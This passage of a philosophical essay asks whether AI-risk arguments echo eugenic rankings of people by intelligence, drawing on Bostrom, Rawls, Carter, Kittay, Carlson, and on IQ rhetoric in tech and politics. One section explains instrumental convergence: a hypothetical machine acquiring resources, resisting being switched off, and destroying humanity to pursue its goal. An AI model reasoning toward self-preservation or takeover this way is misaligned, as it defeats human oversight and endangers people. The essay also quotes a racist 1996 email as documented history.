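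Someone could still believe that clever people should rule other people, and fear machines out of self-interest. Cave argues that an elite that justifies its position by its intelligence must then either give way to cleverer machines or abandon that justification. Its members could say that only human intelligence counts, but their claim to rule would then depend largely on being human.

The fourth premise has a rough counterpart in the risk argument, since people who accept that argument often want to stop companies from building certain machines because of what the machines might do. Eugenicists also appealed to danger, as when Terman called all "feeble-minded" people potential criminals, so that motive alone doesn't separate the two groups. They differ more in what they propose. Virginia operated on Carrie Buck against her will, whereas a law against training a very powerful model would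 not interfere with anyone's body or family.

### The orthogonality thesis

The risk argument separates intelligence from goodness using Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long.

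The thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still not care. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume, because even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrode them. It might also be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or work so differently from us that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

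An online essay, *The Domain of Orthogonality*, disputes this, arguing that if moral truths are self-motivating, a large part of the graph would be empty. That follows only if high intelligence also brings a grasp of moral truths. Bostrom replies that an agent could be perfect at working out means to ends and yet lack some faculty needed to understand morality. This is consistent, though partly because he defined intelligence to exclude that faculty. His other reply, that other desires could override a moral motive, is stronger. A fraudster may know that he is wronging his victims, and even feel some reluctance, but want the money more.

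The thesis undermines one argument for deferring to superior minds. Patients usually follow their doctor's advice because she knows more than they do and wants them to get well. A machine might know more medicine than any doctor but care only about counting grains of sand, and then its knowledge would give us no reason to obey it. The thesis is only a claim about what is possible, though, not a prediction that a superintelligence will have bad goals. Bostrom thinks people might manage to build one that values human welfare. Its advice would be worth having, but its wisdom and kindness wouldn't give it a right to rule.

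A person can deny that intelligence makes people good and still think some people count more than others. Galton could have accepted the orthogonality thesis, as applied to human beings, without giving up eugenics. According to Cave, he thought achievement took zeal and hard work as well as mental ability. If such traits vary independently, a eugenicist can try to breed for all of them. A eugenicist could also believe that brilliant people are worth more, whatever their goals, much as some admirers of a great composer don't care how he treated his family.

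Bostrom's picture of possible minds makes the eugenicists' distinctions look petty. In his example, the personalities of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us but would be close neighbours among all possible minds. Close neighbours can still be ranked, however, and people have built cruel institutions on smaller differences than this. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason for a hierarchy of persons, but rejecting the hierarchy altogether requires a separate argument for equality.

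### Aristotle's doctrine and the fear of machines

Cave's argument is about how people have used the idea of intelligence. Plato proposed that philosophers should rule, which would have been a radical change. Aristotle, a generation later, used differences in reason to defend the society he lived in. He wrote that from birth "some are marked out for subjection, others for rule". In Cave's summary, Aristotle placed men who work with their minds above men who work with their bodies, men above women, and humans above other animals. He added that the lower sort are better off with a master.

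European colonisers later brought technology into the argument. Better ships and guns helped them conquer other peoples, and they took both the inventions and the victories as proof of the superior intellect that supposedly entitled them to conquer.

Cave attributes the Western fear of intelligent machines, expressed in works from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* to the *Terminator* films, partly to this doctrine of natural masters. He also uses the history to explain the researcher Kate Crawford's 2016 observation that the loudest voices in debates about superintelligence were affluent white men. Cave suggests that these men have the most to lose if something more intelligent appears, whereas people who already live under self-declared superiors may find the prospect less alarming.

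Cave's guess is plausible, but he doesn't test it. Testing it would require comparing how much different groups and countries worry about a machine takeover, and separating that worry from general interest in technology. Even if he is right about where the fear comes from, we would still not know whether it is justified.

Defenders can reply that they predict domination without justifying it, as a doctor may predict a death without approving of it. They also predict it for a different reason. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, including staying in existence, keeping one's goals from changing, getting better technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to acquire more computers and to remove anyone who might switch it off. If it expected to calculate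 more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would try to destroy us. Modest goals don't necessarily remove the danger. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources forever to check its count.

In this reasoning, the machine is dangerous because it has a use for whatever we have and the means to take it, which doesn't make it a natural master. A story about superior invaders can even attack the doctrine of natural masters, as H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) does. Its narrator compares the Martians' invasion of England with what European settlers did to the people of Tasmania, and asks whether his readers can fairly complain.

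A critic could reply that people who keep hearing that intelligence naturally leads to domination will come to see domination as legitimate, whatever the speaker intended. They may conclude that whoever is in charge must be cleverer, or that resistance is pointless. This reply is a reconstruction, but it draws on Cave, who takes from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins the idea that an ideology supports those in power by making their position seem "natural, normal, and inevitable". Aristotle mixed description with approval in this way when he called the rule of some over others both necessary and expedient.

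This is a good objection to some ways of presenting the risk. Someone who illustrates it with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, and attributes the conquest to intelligence, repeats the conquerors' flattering explanation and leaves out smallpox and the many local people who fought on the Spanish side. The objection is much weaker against Bostrom's version, in which domination depends on an agent's goals and circumstances. He says that agents competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need to become more intelligent itself. People who warn of a machine takeover also usually think we can prevent it, so they can hardly regard it as the natural order. They could avoid most of the remaining problems by naming the abilities they fear instead of speaking of superior minds.

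### Rawls's circle

People who base equal rights on a human ability face the problem that people have the ability to different degrees. If we have rights because we can reason, those who reason better would seem to have more of them. The political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, solves this with the idea of a range property. If a circle has a radius of 1, points 0.2 and 0.9 from its centre are both inside it, and neither is more inside than the other. Being inside the circle is a range property, because all the points within the range have it equally.

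Rawls bases equality on "moral personality", the capacity to form a plan of life and to have a sense of justice, meaning an effective desire to act justly, at least to a minimum degree. Everyone with this capacity is entitled to the same basic liberties, including children who have yet to develop it. People who are much better than others at applying principles of justice may make good judges, and may receive the benefits that properly go with that office, but they don't get more liberty. Rawls sets the minimum low, and says that no race or recognised group of human beings falls below it.

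Rawls therefore condemns ranking people by worth but not by ability. A hospital could choose its surgeons by examination without wronging those who failed, provided they kept the same basic rights as everyone else. A superintelligence also wouldn't gain extra rights by being far more able than us. The machine that counts sand would not meet Rawls's condition for equal rights, because it has no desire to act justly. Rawls doesn't say whether a being that fails the condition could have equal rights on some other ground.

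Thomas, in *Equality and Inferiority*, discusses the related view that we owe people respect as persons even if they are intellectually inferior. Someone could hold that view and still believe that whole races are inferior, and many people would find such respect insulting. So equal rights may not remove everything wrong with race science.

Rawls also suggests that people tend to think equality can't rest on abilities that vary because they take for granted a theory on which we should maximise something. If the aim is to produce as much satisfaction as possible, it matters how productive people are and how much satisfaction they can feel, and the total may be higher if some people have fewer rights. Differences in ability then lead to differences in rights because of the requirement to maximise, which Rawls's own theory doesn't include.

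### Respect without looking inside

A point's distance from the centre of the circle is as real as its being inside, so why should our rights depend only on being inside? Ian Carter, another political philosopher, answered this in a 2011 article, *Respect and the Basis of Equality*. He argued that once people have the minimum capacities of an agent, we respect them by treating them as opaque. We deal with them as people who can run their own lives, without grading how well they reason or control themselves, which Carter calls opacity respect. An official at a polling station does something similar when she checks that voters are on the register but not how well they understand economics.

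Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, accepts that people's capacities differ. He argues that society constructs a person's status and ought to base it on the range property rather than directly on the varying capacities underneath.

Unlike Rawls's view, opacity respect can condemn the ranking itself, even if no one draws a conclusion about worth from it. Officials who tested a poor woman's intelligence to decide whether she was fit to run her own life would have failed to respect her even if they had then left her alone. But a rule against grading people's capacities could easily forbid too much. Teachers have to judge how well their pupils reason, and people sometimes have to tell a friend that he is in no state to drive.

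Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, responds to an objection of this kind from Christopher Nathan by distinguishing two versions of the view. In the first, only the state owes people opacity respect. In the second, individuals also owe it to each other, but only for the basic capacities that make someone an agent, while the state must also refrain from judging certain other capacities. Both versions allow private people to make ordinary judgements about each other's skills.

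Neither version gives any reason to object to a definition of intelligence that nobody applies to people. Publishing Legg and Hutter's formula didn't grade anyone. But if a government used an estimate of it to score its citizens, the objection would apply, even though the formula takes account only of behaviour, because Carter objects to grading people's capacities however they are measured. The objection doesn't apply to testing AI systems unless some of them are persons, in which case testers would need a special justification, such as the danger to others.

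### People below the threshold

Rawls and Carter both rely on a minimum that some human beings may not reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* discusses people with what it calls radical cognitive disabilities. These limit or prevent the development of capacities that many philosophers regard as the source of full moral status, such as awareness of oneself over time and the ability to act for reasons. The entry stipulates the category and doesn't claim that any particular person belongs to it, because it is very hard to tell from someone's behaviour or brain activity what they are unable to think.

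A threshold is difficult to justify because most of the capacities in question develop gradually. A slight difference near the line greatly changes how others may treat someone, even though much larger differences above it change nothing. Rawls admits that people who permanently lack moral personality "may present a difficulty", but assumes without argument that they would not materially affect his account.

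The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks moral status depends on an individual's own psychological capacities. He accepts the consequence, which Rawls leaves aside, that some human beings have a lower status than the rest of us. He would narrow the gap between how we treat these people and how we treat animals with similar capacities, mostly by treating the animals better.

Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has a profound intellectual disability, rejects this. Iva Martinič explains that Kittay derives moral equality from membership of the human species, which Kittay compares to a family. A child doesn't have to pass a test to belong to a family, and doesn't belong less for being slow to learn. McMahan and others reply that species is a biological classification with no moral importance in itself. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies*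 suggests that neither side can prove it is absolutely right, and that philosophers would do better to discuss the convictions behind the dispute.

Kittay's view rules out ranking human beings by worth, including the two-class ranking that a threshold creates. It allows measuring what people can do, which may be necessary to help them, as Binet intended. It doesn't give a superintelligence a place in the human family, however high its score. Some philosophers find that too restrictive, because a machine that could suffer would seem to have some claim on us regardless of its species. Kittay could agree that the machine had a claim and still deny that its intelligence made the claim stronger than a disabled person's.

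Licia Carlson (2021), in *Why Does Intellectual Disability Matter to Philosophy?*, defines cognitive ableism as a bias in favour of the interests of people who have certain cognitive abilities, or the potential for them, and against people thought to lack them. She argues that philosophers often bring in "the severely cognitively disabled" only to mark the outer limit of moral concern, or to strengthen the case for animals, without learning anything about disabled people's lives.

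McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, gives a different account of why philosophers introduced these comparisons. He says they started from the common belief that it is wrong to harm people with severe cognitive limitations, and argued that common beliefs about animals were inconsistent with it. On this account, they did not want to lower anyone's status. But Carlson is also concerned about the effect of the comparisons, which she thinks spread inaccurate and harmful portraits of people with these limitations.

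Carlson would not object to every measurement of ability, since she wants universities to accommodate students with different needs, which requires finding out what those needs are. But she objects to a standard of normal thinking that institutions maintain by defining some people as abnormal. She also writes that proposals for rationing treatment during the Covid-19 pandemic devalued disabled people's lives and made people with intellectual disabilities in particular seem dispensable. This example supports the critics' premise that people in societies like ours will treat a ranking of ability as a ranking of worth.

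Carlson quotes Chris Gabbard, an English professor who wrote about his disabled son August, on why academics find this prejudice especially hard to avoid. They advance by showing how clever they are. The same is probably true of many AI researchers. A goal-based definition won't correct the prejudice, because most versions would give a person with a profound intellectual disability a very low score, and a reader who already thinks that cleverness gives a life its value will conclude that this person's life is worth less.

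### Minds with stronger claims

Some writers who worry about AI do attach value to greater minds. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), Bostrom replies to critics of human enhancement who fear that enhanced people would lose their dignity or threaten everyone else's. He distinguishes dignity as a moral status that entitles its holder to a basic level of respect from dignity as a kind of excellence or nobility. He argues that posthumans could have both kinds and that ordinary humans would keep theirs. He points out that modern societies already include exceptionally talented people and people with reduced mental capacities, who live together in peace.

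Excellence comes in degrees, so someone who accepts Bostrom's distinction could say that a posthuman is more admirable than we are but has no greater right to respect. Rawls could accept this, since he too separates equal rights from the honours people earn. Carlson might ask who decides which qualities count as excellent, and why mental power so often ranks near the top.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom go further in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), where they describe two main kinds of digital minds whose moral claims are stronger than ours. A "super-beneficiary" gets more well-being than a human would from the same resources, perhaps because it runs faster, needs less to stay alive or feels more intense pleasure. A "super-patient" has a higher moral status, so its interests count for more than equally strong human interests.

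Suppose the same amount of electricity gives a human being 1 unit of well-being and a digital mind 1,000. Someone maximising total well-being would give all the electricity to the digital mind and leave humans with none. Rawls blamed this kind of reasoning for unequal rights. It needn't involve intelligence, since even a rather stupid digital mind could be a super-beneficiary if it were capable of great happiness. A brilliant machine might not benefit from anything if it felt nothing.

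Super-patients are closer to the old hierarchy, because one reason to give a mind higher status would be its greater mental capacities. If our minds give us higher status than mice, then by the same reasoning a mind that surpassed ours by as much would have higher status than us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several philosophers treat moral status as a matter of degree, and they would have to explain why the degrees should stop at the human level. Rawls can block the inference, because on his account everyone inside the circle has equal status.

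Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, and they don't recommend giving digital minds everything. The first policy gives all resources to humans, the second gives all to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. The third is almost the best possible for total well-being, and in a vastly richer economy it could also be very good for humans. They warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that naively respecting those interests could be disastrous for humanity. They therefore want us to plan in advance which kinds of digital minds to create.

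A critic can fairly call this a conditional hierarchy of persons, because some persons would have stronger moral claims than others if such minds existed and if moral claims grew with the capacity to benefit or with mental capacities. The proposal also involves choosing which minds will exist. Unlike eugenics, however, it doesn't rank groups of human beings, and it calls for caution about creating the minds with the strongest claims, whereas Galton wanted as many people of the supposedly best kind as possible.

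Defining intelligence as goal achievement neither implies nor excludes any of these conclusions. Suppose two people accept Legg and Hutter's formula and agree about every agent's score, but one follows Rawls and the other thinks that more intelligent beings matter more. They would disagree about whom to rescue first from a burning building, and neither could use the formula to settle the disagreement. A defender who wants to reject the second person's view has to argue for a principle of equality, and then say what it implies for people with radical cognitive disabilities and for machines that might be persons.

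## How the word is used in practice

Someone can define intelligence as goal achievement in a paper and still mean IQ in an interview. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly keep to their definitions when they argue that machines could be dangerous. Writers on AI stray from such definitions more when they place minds on a scale, describe progress to the public, or talk about who is clever.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

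In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky describes two diagrams from his lectures. One shows the everyday scale of intelligence, which he calls "parochial", as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The other places a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line that continues to the right. He writes that a chimp couldn't tell the village idiot from Einstein, and that the distance between the two is tiny "in the space of brain designs" because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum.

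Bostrom adopted the comparison in *Superintelligence* to help explain why progress in AI might surprise us. A machine could seem stupid for years while it was less intelligent than every human, and then pass the village idiot and Einstein in quick succession.

A critic can object that the diagram puts people on the same line as animals and machines, with some people closer to the chimp than others. The label makes this worse, because early testers used "idiot" as a technical term for people with the lowest mental ages. One reader, commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] My Childhood Role Model*, took the label in that old sense and argued that such a person is probably much less intelligent than the average chimp, and that Koko the gorilla might count as moderately to severely disabled by human standards. Yudkowsky made neither claim, and his diagram has every human above the chimp, but it still prompted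 the reader to compare disabled people with apes.

A defender can answer that the diagram was meant to make human differences look small. Terman wanted to measure small differences among schoolchildren and act on them, but that aim makes little sense if the whole human range is a dot on the diagram. Some of Yudkowsky's listeners resisted the idea. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right", and Yudkowsky was speechless.

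The defender is right about the purpose of the diagram, but its scale doesn't match Yudkowsky's definition. He defines intelligence by what an agent achieves with its resources, then supports the claim that human differences are tiny by comparing brain anatomy, although two very similar brains can achieve very different things.

He also does not treat the scale as a neutral measure. He writes that his ideal of intelligence was never Einstein but "my dream of an AI", and he places "the better class of God" on the right-hand side of the line. He therefore uses "intelligence" as both a measure and a term of praise in the same essay, although his praise is for imaginary minds and implies nothing about which people matter more.

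### How wide is the human range?

The claim that people are nearly equal in intelligence is also disputable. The blogger Scott Alexander found it convincing until he read work by the AI researcher Katja Grace. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander (2017) reports her finding that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. If the human range were very small, the programs should have crossed it almost at once.

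Alexander considers several explanations. Chess may be so unnatural for human brains that bad players use hardly any of their real ability, or machines may be far above us at some parts of a task and far below us at others. He thinks the data best fit the explanation that the human range really is immense, though he isn't sure. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. People would then take up 150 of the 190 points between a mouse and Einstein.

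Alexander looks for a real measure that might settle the matter and tries the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (five times, against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (5 units, against 2). He doesn't know which comparison to use.

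He then cites a sample of 46 European-American men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and adds that there are "further differences by race and gender". He calls brain size a very weak proxy for intelligence and draws no conclusion about any group. Still, a question about how fast AI will improve led him to compare brain volumes, which is close to the skull measurement that nineteenth-century scientists used to rank races. Cave writes that the evidence had discredited craniometry by the middle of that century.

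*What is superintelligence?* (2016), an explainer about AI risk, uses an imaginary "augmented 'IQ' scale" on which a rat scores 10, a chimp 30, the village idiot 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. It correctly warns, in capital letters, that IQ doesn't work like this. But the scale was meant to convey Yudkowsky's picture and shows nearly the opposite, because almost three quarters of it lies between the village idiot and Einstein.

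Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from one to the other, though he could still be right that human brains are almost identical in design. But anyone who answers the charge of eugenics by saying that differences between people are tiny relies on an empirical claim that may be false. Equal rights would need some other basis if Alexander's scale were closer to the truth.

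### Bostrom's email and apology

The best-documented case of a leading writer on AI risk equating intelligence with IQ is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians mailing list on 24 August 1996, when he was a student in London. In *Re: Offending People's Minds*, he wrote that he liked the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and thought it was true. He said he thought Black people probably had a lower average IQ than mankind in general, and that "IQ is highly correlated with what we normally mean by 'smart'" and "stupid". He also said that he did not dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly, and that he might be wrong about the facts. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear the sentence.

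Bostrom defended the wording six days later. Eric Watt Forste (1996), another member of the list, quotes him as suggesting that a group made up of Bostrom, Forste and everyone with an IQ below 85 would be "stupid". Bostrom was arguing that a statement about a group needn't apply to each member. Forste replied that anyone who insisted on speaking in such easily misunderstood ways would run into trouble.

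Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive. His *Apology for an Old Email* withdraws some parts of it more clearly than others.

| Subject | The 1996 email | The 2023 apology |
|---|---|---|
| The slur | Used to show how others would hear him | Calls it "repulsive" and apologises |
| The email as a whole | | Repudiates it completely and denies that it represented his views "then or now" |
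| Average IQ of Black people | Probably lower than that of mankind in general | No separate retraction; attributes some disparities in cognitive capacity to unequal education, nutrition and health care |
| Genetic causes of group differences | Not mentioned | Leaves the question to people with more relevant knowledge |
| Whether IQ measures being smart | Says the two are highly correlated | Not mentioned |
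| Eugenics | Not mentioned | Opposes it "as the term is commonly understood"; favours wide parental choice, including some enhancements |

The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email* noted that Bostrom did not explicitly apologise for the substance of his comments about IQ. Oxford University condemned the views in the email and opened an investigation. According to the outcome Bostrom posted on his page, the university concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

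Effective altruists argued more about Bostrom's apology than about the email. All sides condemned the email, titotal (2023) wrote in *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?*. Some people defended the apology, saying that nothing in it was technically inaccurate. titotal answered that accuracy is the wrong test for an apology, and thought this one was among the worst they had ever seen. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote in *[Linkpost] Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* that the apology read as though Bostrom might still hold the views to some degree.

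Bostrom's blanket repudiation covers the claim about average IQ, so it would be unfair to say that he stands by it, but he hasn't called it false. The email supports Gebru and Torres's claim about attitudes in the movement, at least for one important member in 1996. It doesn't show where he got his later definition of intelligence as means-ends skill, which doesn't mention IQ. But when he and Carl Shulman estimated what genetic selection for intelligence could achieve, they went back to IQ points.

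### IQ points as a unit of progress

Company leaders have less reason to be careful with the word, because they are promoting products. TechCrunch's *Why IQ is a poor test for AI* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said of AI progress that "every year we move one standard deviation of IQ". He said this was "not scientifically accurate" and just a "vibe".

IQ ranks people against each other, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the number of people limits how high the scale can go. With about eight billion people alive, a normal curve puts the highest-ranking person at an IQ of roughly 195. A machine that started at 100 and gained 15 points a year would pass that in a little over six years, and there would then be nobody to compare it with.

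The same article cites experts who call IQ a misleading measure of AI, among them Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford. One expert says using human measures for machines is like "comparing apples with oranges". IQ tests also reward a strong working memory and familiarity with Western culture, which gives an advantage to models, since they have enormous memories and have learned from much of the web.

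People still give IQ tests to models. In July 2026 the Chinese site ifeng Tech announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was cleverer than 99 per cent of humanity. Tracking AI, a site run independently of the AI companies, had given it a score of 136 on unpublished questions, which keep models from memorising the answers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 130.

*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, arrives at IQ in a different way. It estimates how rare a person has to be to match a machine at some task, then uses the bell curve to convert that rarity to an IQ. About 1 person in 40 has an IQ above 130, for example, and about 1 in 750 above 145. If 4,100 of the 4.1 million Americans born in a given year, or 1 in 1,000, could reach a certain level in a mathematics competition, a machine that reached it would have a "Math-IQ" of about 146. The method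 starts with success at a task, as a goal-based definition requires, and ends by ranking the machine against human beings. The conversion takes one line of arithmetic, which helps to explain why people move so easily from the idea of achieving goals to that of ranking by IQ.

Altman doesn't always speak this way. In late 2025, according to Fortune, he told the newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". This claim is about capability and fits the goal-based definitions well. By November 2026 he was again ranking AI against people, though without IQ points, saying that AI models were mostly smarter than top scientists. He also wanted people to "remain in control of the future", according to The Express Tribune's report of those remarks (2026).

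In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Mike Brock (2026) says he thinks the people building AI have never justified their assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, an objection that is broader than one to IQ. He names Altman's essay *Three Observations* as one of the plainest statements of this assumption. Altman wrote there that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount. This rule uses the single scale that Brock dislikes but involves no comparison with people, so someone can treat intelligence as a quantity without referring to IQ.

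### IQ in American politics

The historian Quinn Slobodian describes the political setting in the Guardian's *Maga's sinister obsession with IQ is leading us towards an inhuman future* (2025). Donald Trump regularly insults people as "low-IQ", and "high-IQ" is standard praise on the technology right. Peter Thiel complained in 2014 that too many Republican leaders had lower IQs than their Democratic counterparts. The software engineer Curtis Yarvin, whose work Vice President JD Vance has cited, once suggested that IQ tests could disqualify voters in post-apartheid South Africa. An older Silicon Valley precedent is William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, who proposed paying people with below-average IQs to be sterilised.

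Yarvin's suggestion would create a hierarchy of persons in the full sense, because it would take a political right away from people with low scores. Shockley's proposal is eugenics by any definition. These examples are good evidence that some influential people will treat a ranking by ability as a ranking by worth or entitlement.

Slobodian is less convincing when he connects belief in fixed IQ with the Trump administration's dismantling of the Department of Education. Someone who thought intelligence was hardwired might well see little use in the department, but so might someone who wanted to cut spending or have states run schools. He also doesn't discuss definitions of machine intelligence, and neither Trump nor Yarvin leads a company building AGI.

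Slobodian mainly argues that the coalition's hopes for AI undermine its regard for IQ. People valued a high IQ partly because it led to good jobs in finance, technology and the professions. If AI takes over those jobs, IQ loses that value. Elon Musk has said that "we are all extremely dumb" compared with the digital superintelligence he hopes to build. Slobodian may be right about the jobs, but people can keep using a status marker after it stops being useful, as they do with aristocratic titles.

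### Brilliance and recruitment

The way a field talks about intelligence may affect who joins it. Cave relies here on a 2015 study in *Science* by the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and two colleagues. They surveyed 1,820 professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students in 30 disciplines at American universities. They asked participants how far they agreed, for example, that being a top scholar in their field requires a special aptitude that can't be taught. They then averaged the answers for each discipline and compared the averages with women's share of its new PhDs.

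Disciplines that emphasized brilliance more tended to have a smaller share of women. The correlation was about −0.6, so the emphasis on brilliance was associated with roughly a third of the variation in women's share. The correlation for African Americans was a little weaker. Working hours and selectivity explained the pattern less well. The researchers explained it by arguing that American culture associates raw intellectual talent with men more than with women, and stereotypes African Americans in a similar way.

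The economists Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn reanalysed the data and reported that the effect for women disappeared when they accounted for each field's mathematics and verbal test scores. Cimpian and Leslie replied that the added measures overlapped too heavily for the analysis to separate their effects, and that the result held when they avoided this problem. In a follow-up survey, they and Meredith Meyer found that the fields people outside universities thought needed brilliance also tended to have fewer women. All of this evidence is correlational, so a field might have few women because it prizes brilliance, or its members might have come to prize brilliance because most of them were men.

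The study covered academic disciplines, including computer science, but it didn't ask about AGI or test how any definition of machine intelligence affects people. Cave extends the finding to companies, noting that women held between a fifth and just under a third of technical jobs at several large technology firms. He also cites a 2010 study in which managers favoured men over equally good women more strongly in organisations that stressed meritocracy. He further suggests, but only as a hypothesis, that hype about AI will help to keep women and minorities out. If that hypothesis is correct, a goal-based definition would give little protection, since a laboratory could use Legg and Hutter's definition of machine intelligence and still hire for "genius".

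### What would decide between them

Defenders can reply that the three-step argument about AI risk doesn't depend on the attitudes of individuals, so it would be just as strong without Bostrom's email, Altman's remark about standard deviations and everything Yarvin has written. This is correct, and it fully answers anyone who offers the email as a reason to think that machines won't be dangerous.

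Critics can answer that they are asking about a concept's social effect, which depends on how people use it. Far more people hear an executive compare a model with top scientists than read a formula for universal intelligence. But critics who give this answer must show how the concept is usually used and how that use affects people, and a collection of bad examples can't show either.

A systematic coding of texts could show how people who write about advanced AI use the word "intelligence". Researchers would draw a random sample of papers, books, company announcements, interviews and job advertisements on the subject. Two coders, working separately, would mark each use of "intelligence" or "smart" as a claim about achieving goals, a reference to IQ or other tests, a comparison with kinds of people, or praise. A control sample from another field, such as biotechnology, would show whether AI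 writers rank people unusually often. Neither side seems to rely on a study of this kind. Silva and Oduro's classification of safety papers comes closest, but they counted mentions of race and of harms to society, and they used abstracts, where authors are likely to be most careful with their words.

Testing whether the word "intelligent" affects how readers judge people would take an experiment. One group would read the risk argument with "more intelligent than us" throughout, and another would read it with "more capable than us at getting what they pursue". Both would then answer questions about people, such as whether votes should depend on a test or how much to spend on services for people with intellectual disabilities. If the first group were more willing to rank people, writers on AI risk would have a strong reason to change their vocabulary, even though their argument would be just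 as sound. If a large experiment found no difference, critics would have to look for the harm somewhere other than the word.
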